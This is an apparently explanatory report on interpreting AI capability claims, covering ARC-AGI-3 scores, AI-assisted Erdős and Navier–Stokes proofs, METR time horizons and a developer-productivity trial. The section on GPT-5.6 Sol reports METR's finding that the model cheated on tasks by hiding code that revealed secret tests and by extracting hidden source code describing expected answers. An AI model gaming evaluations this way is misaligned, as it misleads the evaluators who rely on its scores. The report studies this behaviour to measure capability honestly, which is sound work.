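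None of these results comes with verification by ARC Prize, so they remain claims by the people who built or chose the setups. ARC Prize does not accept public-set scores as a measure of progress, and by default it does not verify entries on its community leaderboard, where developers can post such results. Berman and Strands Agents have published their code, so others can repeat the runs to check the scores, but this would not show how Opus 5 does on unpublished games with the same tools.

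These runs are also weak evidence about the effect of memory alone, because Opus 5 gained the ability to run programs at the same time. A program can try thousands of move sequences without using any actions in the real game. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a similar setup, it described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and noted that the human testers had no such tools.

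ARC Prize attributes the verified 30.2% to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the result fits training on this genre of puzzle, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

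### Results since September

More models have since come close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table that runs to 20 November 2026, includes the following.

| Date in the table | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 5.81% |
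| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The summary has one ARC-AGI-3 column and does not name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter result, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, which is from the Standard harness. TNW had to correct this same comparison. The new scores are also hard to interpret, because Sonnet 5.5 may be a weaker model than GPT-6.1 Sol, or ARC Prize may have tested it with less memory.

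High scores on the semi-private set also become slightly less informative over time, because every test sends the games to another company's servers. ARC Prize requires these companies not to retain the games, and it monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap could be a sign of leakage. It also relies on new versions of the benchmark as a safeguard.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

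According to TNW, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test this in a narrow setting. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. Much of what people learn to do has none of these features. To infer AGI from the score, one would have to show that success in such games predicts success at learning in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this kind of step conceptualization. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark, before Astra succeeded, that a perfect score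 would not prove AGI.

ARC Prize did get another prediction wrong. It expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

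Other tests showed smaller gains. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, at first gave Astra the same score on its general index as the model it replaced. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which the games do not measure. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

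## Claims of mathematical and scientific discovery

ARC Prize has to guard its games against leaks because solutions to them exist. A mathematics problem that no one has solved has no solution for a model to memorise, but a problem described as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, but other people had already published the solutions.

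### What GPT-5 found

Thomas Bloom's erdosproblems.com catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how a claim about GPT-5's work on these problems grew. An early post credited GPT-5 with settling problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

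A problem listed as open may already have been solved. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), Bloom said that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

GPT-5's literature search was still worth reporting, because a paper can settle an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős, and a mathematician who misses it may spend months proving the same result again. GPT-5 found ten solutions that the maintainer of the problem catalogue had missed. To judge how good it is at such searches, we would also need to know how many problems it searched for and how often it returned a paper that didn't contain a solution.

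Some of the criticism went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But Weil, not the model, presented the answers as new, and the first post had said that problem 339 was solved long ago. Olson also took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting less clear. But the episode was evidence of poor checking by OpenAI's staff, and it did not settle whether GPT-5 or a later model could prove something new.

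### Later proofs

By January 2026, Bloom's site credited AI systems with helping to produce several new solutions. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reports that independent assessments now distinguished problems where a model made progress by itself from those where it found earlier work.

Even with that distinction, solutions are hard to count. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) trace the nine statements to seven problems and consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. A fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two remain open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

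More important results followed in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture (problem 90), which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183 among them. Bloom had rejected Weil's claim and criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI solved were obscure. He and Adamczewski nevertheless call the solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183 a watershed. Anyone who had concluded from the GPT-5 episode that language models can only look up solutions to Erdős problems would have been wrong within months.

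Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in the August announcement used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. The proofs may still be correct, but less of their content was new than OpenAI had suggested.

The cost was also unclear. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison understood this as up to $2,000 per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success.

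### What a discovery claim has to state

In a 2026 lecture summarised by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao complained more broadly that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost. He also said they don't make clear how much mathematicians guided the model or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Together with the need to check the result, these points give five scope conditions for a claim of discovery.

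| Condition | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Whether the result or its main idea was already known, and who looked |
| Verification | Who or what checked the result, and whether they checked the statement people care about |
| Human contribution | Who chose the problem, suggested approaches, passed on ideas and wrote the paper |
| Attempts | How many problems and runs there were, including failures |
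| Cost | What all the attempts cost, including the failures |

### FrontierMath Erdős: two, five and seventeen

The research organisation Epoch AI built a benchmark to supply this information. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes its 68 problems, which Bloom chose from the 652 still open on his site because a person's solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It has no internet access, but it gets persistent memory, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Each model has one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

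A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. These scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better, since zero out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.3%. Repeated attempts provide stronger evidence. Astra solved problem 74 in six attempts out of six and problem 126 in four out of four, never spending more than $271 on a solution, while each of the other models failed at both within $300. (Epoch AI varied the agent's setup in some of the repeats.)

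The score of two also depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated its costs at Sol's rates and let it spend almost twice the intended limit. In that run, Astra also disproved problem 1, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and excluded this solution. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three.

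Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the numbers are powers of two, as in that example, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets in which the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ, but Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's proof shows that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

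Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems at least once. The cheapest successful attempts, one for each problem, cost $1,586 in total. A company that reported only those runs would understate the cost of the whole search by a factor of more than 100.

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none. These failures do not show that it cannot solve those problems. It solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, and when the chance of success is one in three, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time.

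The score of two out of 68 measures how often Astra solves a problem from this list in one attempt for $300, and it is the figure to use when comparing models. Astra has solved five problems with more money and more attempts, but that count is not a success rate because Epoch AI gave some problems more attempts than others.

Both counts may understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a model can find a proof but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

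Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems had been solved by 29 October. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it is not a score for any model. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Someone who still said in November that AI could solve only 3% of these problems would be understating what it could do.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

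On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the outcomes the official problem accepts as a solution. The proof does not settle what happens without such a force.

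OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in some detail how people steered the work. Staff began after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two Millennium problems. They had the agents try all the open ones, with separate groups looking for a proof and a disproof. When one group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The group that found the proof, 88 hours after the start, had about 10,000 agents working at once. Saying that the model solved the problem unaided would therefore be an overclaim.

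The whole effort used about 300 billion output tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports an allegation that it cost $15 million.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already used the central strategy, which combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. However, the outside force in their construction was not smooth enough to meet the prize conditions. Quanta Magazine describes the missing step as finding a version with a smooth force.

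The system may also have benefited from unpublished work, but this is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to solve a version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have gained access to that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication and says the proofs differ significantly, but concedes that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If that happened, it would not affect whether the proof is correct, but the proof would be weaker evidence of what the model can discover by itself.

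Astra wrote a Lean version of the proof in another 17 hours, and it passed the check. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the official problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, described the problem in October as "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed examination. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* says that the institute considers an award only after publication and at least two years of scrutiny. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

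### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it also gave the number of problems the model had attempted, about 4,000. The ratio of families to problems, about 9%, is not a success rate, because one family can contain several results and some results are only partial progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

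OpenAI said that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Readers cannot tell from that average how much computing was used on the unsuccessful problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure, but some of the most striking, including one related to the Riemann hypothesis, did not.

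OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

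OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can check without having the model. Within a day, it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

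According to Mediafax, the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had said that its participation was not a validation of the results and that mathematicians still had to examine the work. Engadget nevertheless described the results as confirmed by the group. Their examination may take a while. One mathematician told Information Age that a paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

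### A hypothetical case from biology

The same question of credit could arise in laboratory science. Suppose a company says its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a research group replies that it had studied the system for years and had described its findings to the model.

The phrase "helped to discover" can mean anything from proposing the central idea to tidying up someone else's. If the group's findings were in the model's context or training data, the model contributed only what it added to them. Experiments could establish whether the enzyme system works as described, but not who found it. To establish that, someone would have to compare the group's dated records with full transcripts of the model's work and an account of the data the company used to train it.

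## METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures capability in terms of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. People already plan work by time, whereas an employer can't judge from a count of solved Erdős problems how much programming a model can take over. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

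The graph of this trend spread widely, often without its conditions. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's result as the longest task the model can complete and leaves out the success rate.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. They take a person anywhere from about a second to at most 30 hours. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work fast, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes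 one person one hour and another person four counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it often uses an expert's estimate.

The model can use tools and take many steps, up to a limit on time and tokens. METR adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six to eight times on each task in the main set. Every run either passes or fails.

METR then fits a curve to the results. In March, METR (2026) set out the formula, which simplifies to

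*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the model completes a task of length *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)¹ᐟᵝ

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. METR chooses *h* and β separately for each model to make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. To calculate the 95% interval, it repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refits the curve each time.

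### What Opus 4.5's five hours mean

On the original suite of 170 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. Since 27 minutes is 9.3% of 289 minutes, β has to be about 0.585. For a one-hour task, the formula then gives

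*p* = 1 / (1 + (60 / 289)^0.585) ≈ 71%

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 will fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, but someone who hears that it "can do five hours of work" will probably assume that it can be trusted with one hour of work. If a day's work consists of five separate one-hour tasks with independent outcomes, the model will get all five right about 19% of the time. METR would not call that day a five-hour task, because it reserves the term for connected work, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault.

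The table also shows why a doubled horizon does not make a model twice as good. If Opus 4.5's horizon doubled and β stayed the same, its predicted success on one-hour tasks would rise only from 71% to 79%.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, it would raise the chance only to about 58%.

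The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a person. Readers also often mistake them for the time an AI can work alone. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, explained the horizon as how long a system can keep going before it gets lost or needs help. An AI that succeeds at a task is usually several times faster than a person, and one that runs all night may have accomplished nothing.

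The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and switched testing software, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the model had not changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to chance. In March it also corrected a fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

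The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older models, and concluded that it mainly does better on long tasks. That may be right, but the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. A curve with two parameters can't fit the data everywhere, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon.

METR demonstrated a related effect with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, by altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. In the original data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon.

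### When the tasks ran out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. By early 2026, it had too few long tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

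METR calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of this size are likely to exaggerate the length of the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be listed among the longest if someone overestimated it. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A handful of tasks could shift the estimate by hours. When METR excluded the 15% of its tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks on which the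 model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

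The phrase "at least 16 hours" slightly overstates the result, because the interval starts at 8.5 hours and a true horizon of 10 hours is compatible with the data. The 16 hours are better understood as the point where the suite stops being informative. The result supports saying that Mythos did well enough on the longest tasks that METR could not find where its success rate falls below half. Treating 16 hours as the limit of its ability would be an underclaim, but the lack of a measured limit is not evidence that there isn't one. The result also can't establish that Mythos is a third better than Opus 4.6, or how fast horizons grew that spring. If the next model also scored "at least 16 hours", that would not show that progress had stalled.

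Some commentators said Mythos had broken the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, where Mythos's horizon was about four hours, well within the range of the suite.

Higher success rates are harder to measure than his reply suggests. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Nearly all of them would have to be free of faults, because if 2% were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Putting 99% into the formula anyway gives seven seconds for Opus 4.5, but that number mostly reflects the assumed shape of the curve.

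### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The next difficulty was deciding what counted as a success. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

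The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The three rules can give different success rates for the same runs. Suppose a model attempts a task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating and 83% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all six runs, its success rate is 0% under the first rule and 100% under the third, while the second leaves no runs from which to calculate a rate.

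METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure suits a customer who needs the work done as specified. However, it may understate ability when the aim is to judge danger, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability supports discarding the cheating runs, since a run that steals the answer is not an attempt at the task. But Sol cheated so often on some of the most informative long tasks that discarding those runs left no data for those tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is nearly six years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get the scoring program to record a pass, by any means.

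METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may not hold under other prompts or wording.

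Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* used the 11.3-hour estimate to place Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The intervals for the three models overlap so much that they give little support for that order. METR says comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

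### Which tasks, and whose time

A time horizon is specific to a kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use. METR's January note reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. The note also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, and the note offers no explanation for the result.

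Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they don't involve working with others, rarely punish mistakes and leave little room for judgement because a program has to score them. He thinks it is hard to draw any substantial conclusion from the benchmark. METR accepts most of the facts behind this objection, several of which Witkin took from METR's own paper. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

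Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small, biased sample of its peers. METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired. Its contractors were also new to each task, whereas an employee usually knows the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee might need much less time, so the same model's horizon would be shorter if measured in that employee's hours.

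METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single model's horizon. If every human time were recorded as twice its true value, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. This answers objections about errors that affect all tasks equally, but not about errors that grow with the length of the task. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack timed human attempts, so systematic errors in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Training could also distort the trend, because developers can train models on any kind of task that a program can score.

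The small number of tasks limits what the trend can show over short periods. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The Decoder shortened this to say that the whole test "only covers 14 samples". *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years, but argues that the test is too noisy to tell apart models whose abilities obviously differ.

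When METR revised its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, while the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The evidence for rapid growth over several years is therefore much better than the evidence about how much it has recently sped up.

A manager can't tell from time horizons which work to hand over to AI. METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to notice. Measuring how much time AI saves takes a different kind of study, such as METR's trial with software developers.

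### Evidence from later in 2026

METR has since tried a measure that does not depend on passing or failing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget with which an AI and a person would each achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The result covers only one task, and METR considers the cost of the human work very uncertain.

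METR used another measure, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, when it examined the company's progress from the inside. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Time horizons have the same limitation. Later in November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

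Companies have begun to publish success rates for their own work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he concludes that they badly misrepresent what AI can do in real research.

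Part of that gap arises because METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take generally skilled programmers. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap. His benchmark figures for the current models also come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into time horizons, not from METR measurements.

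The mix of tasks also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the models' progress. Naam's comparison is still good evidence against using an extrapolated benchmark horizon to predict the length of tasks a research laboratory can safely delegate.

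## Trials of how much AI helps people

Time horizons describe what an AI agent completes by itself. Many people instead use AI as an assistant and want to know about uplift, which is how much AI help improves people's performance. Uplift can't be inferred from a model's test scores. A model that solves half of a set of problems gives no uplift to someone who would have solved all of them anyway, and it may waste that person's time.

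The best way to measure uplift is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI or which tasks they may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, so the AI probably explains any large difference in results. That difference describes only the people, tools and months studied. Two trials that ran in 2025, one with expert programmers and one with beginners in a biology laboratory, produced results that are easy to quote without mentioning these conditions.

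### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because developers listed the tasks first, they couldn't look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces, as they could in studies that count finished pieces of code.

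On tasks where the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. Economics experts had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

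The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. This is reasonable evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but poor evidence about how much. The interval widened somewhat when Becker and colleagues accounted for chance in the choice of developers as well as in the tasks. The trial had only sixteen developers, which is a small sample of programmers even if each completes many tasks.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers overestimated the AI and so used it when it didn't help. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The projects were large and complicated, the developers already knew them well, and much of what they knew was not written down. One developer said the AI often behaved like a new contributor to the project. The explanation about unwritten knowledge is partly about memory, since the developers remembered years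 of a project's history that the AI had no access to. The trial can't show how the same models would have done with good notes on that history.

METR also had preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a correct solution to tasks from these projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works would count many of these attempts as successes, even though a developer would still have to complete the work.

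The trial provides little evidence about subgroups, such as developers with more experience using Cursor. At first, only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours' experience with it, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a speedup. After publication, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours of experience before the study. This developer had been slower with AI, and including both brought the estimated effect for this group to about zero.

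### What the headlines left out

Becker and colleagues expected people to overgeneralize, and listed six claims that their study does not support.

| Claim the study does not support | Reason |
|---|---|
| AI does not speed up many or most software developers | These developers and projects may not represent most software work |
| AI does not speed up people in other fields | The trial covered only software |
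| AI will not speed up developers in this setting in the near future | Progress is hard to predict and has been substantial |
| No way of using existing AI would produce a speedup in this setting | Better prompting, more computation or training on the project might |
| Developers with much more AI experience would not be faster | Much more practice could plausibly help |
| AI did not speed up these developers on any tasks | By METR's estimates, some of the developers were faster with AI |

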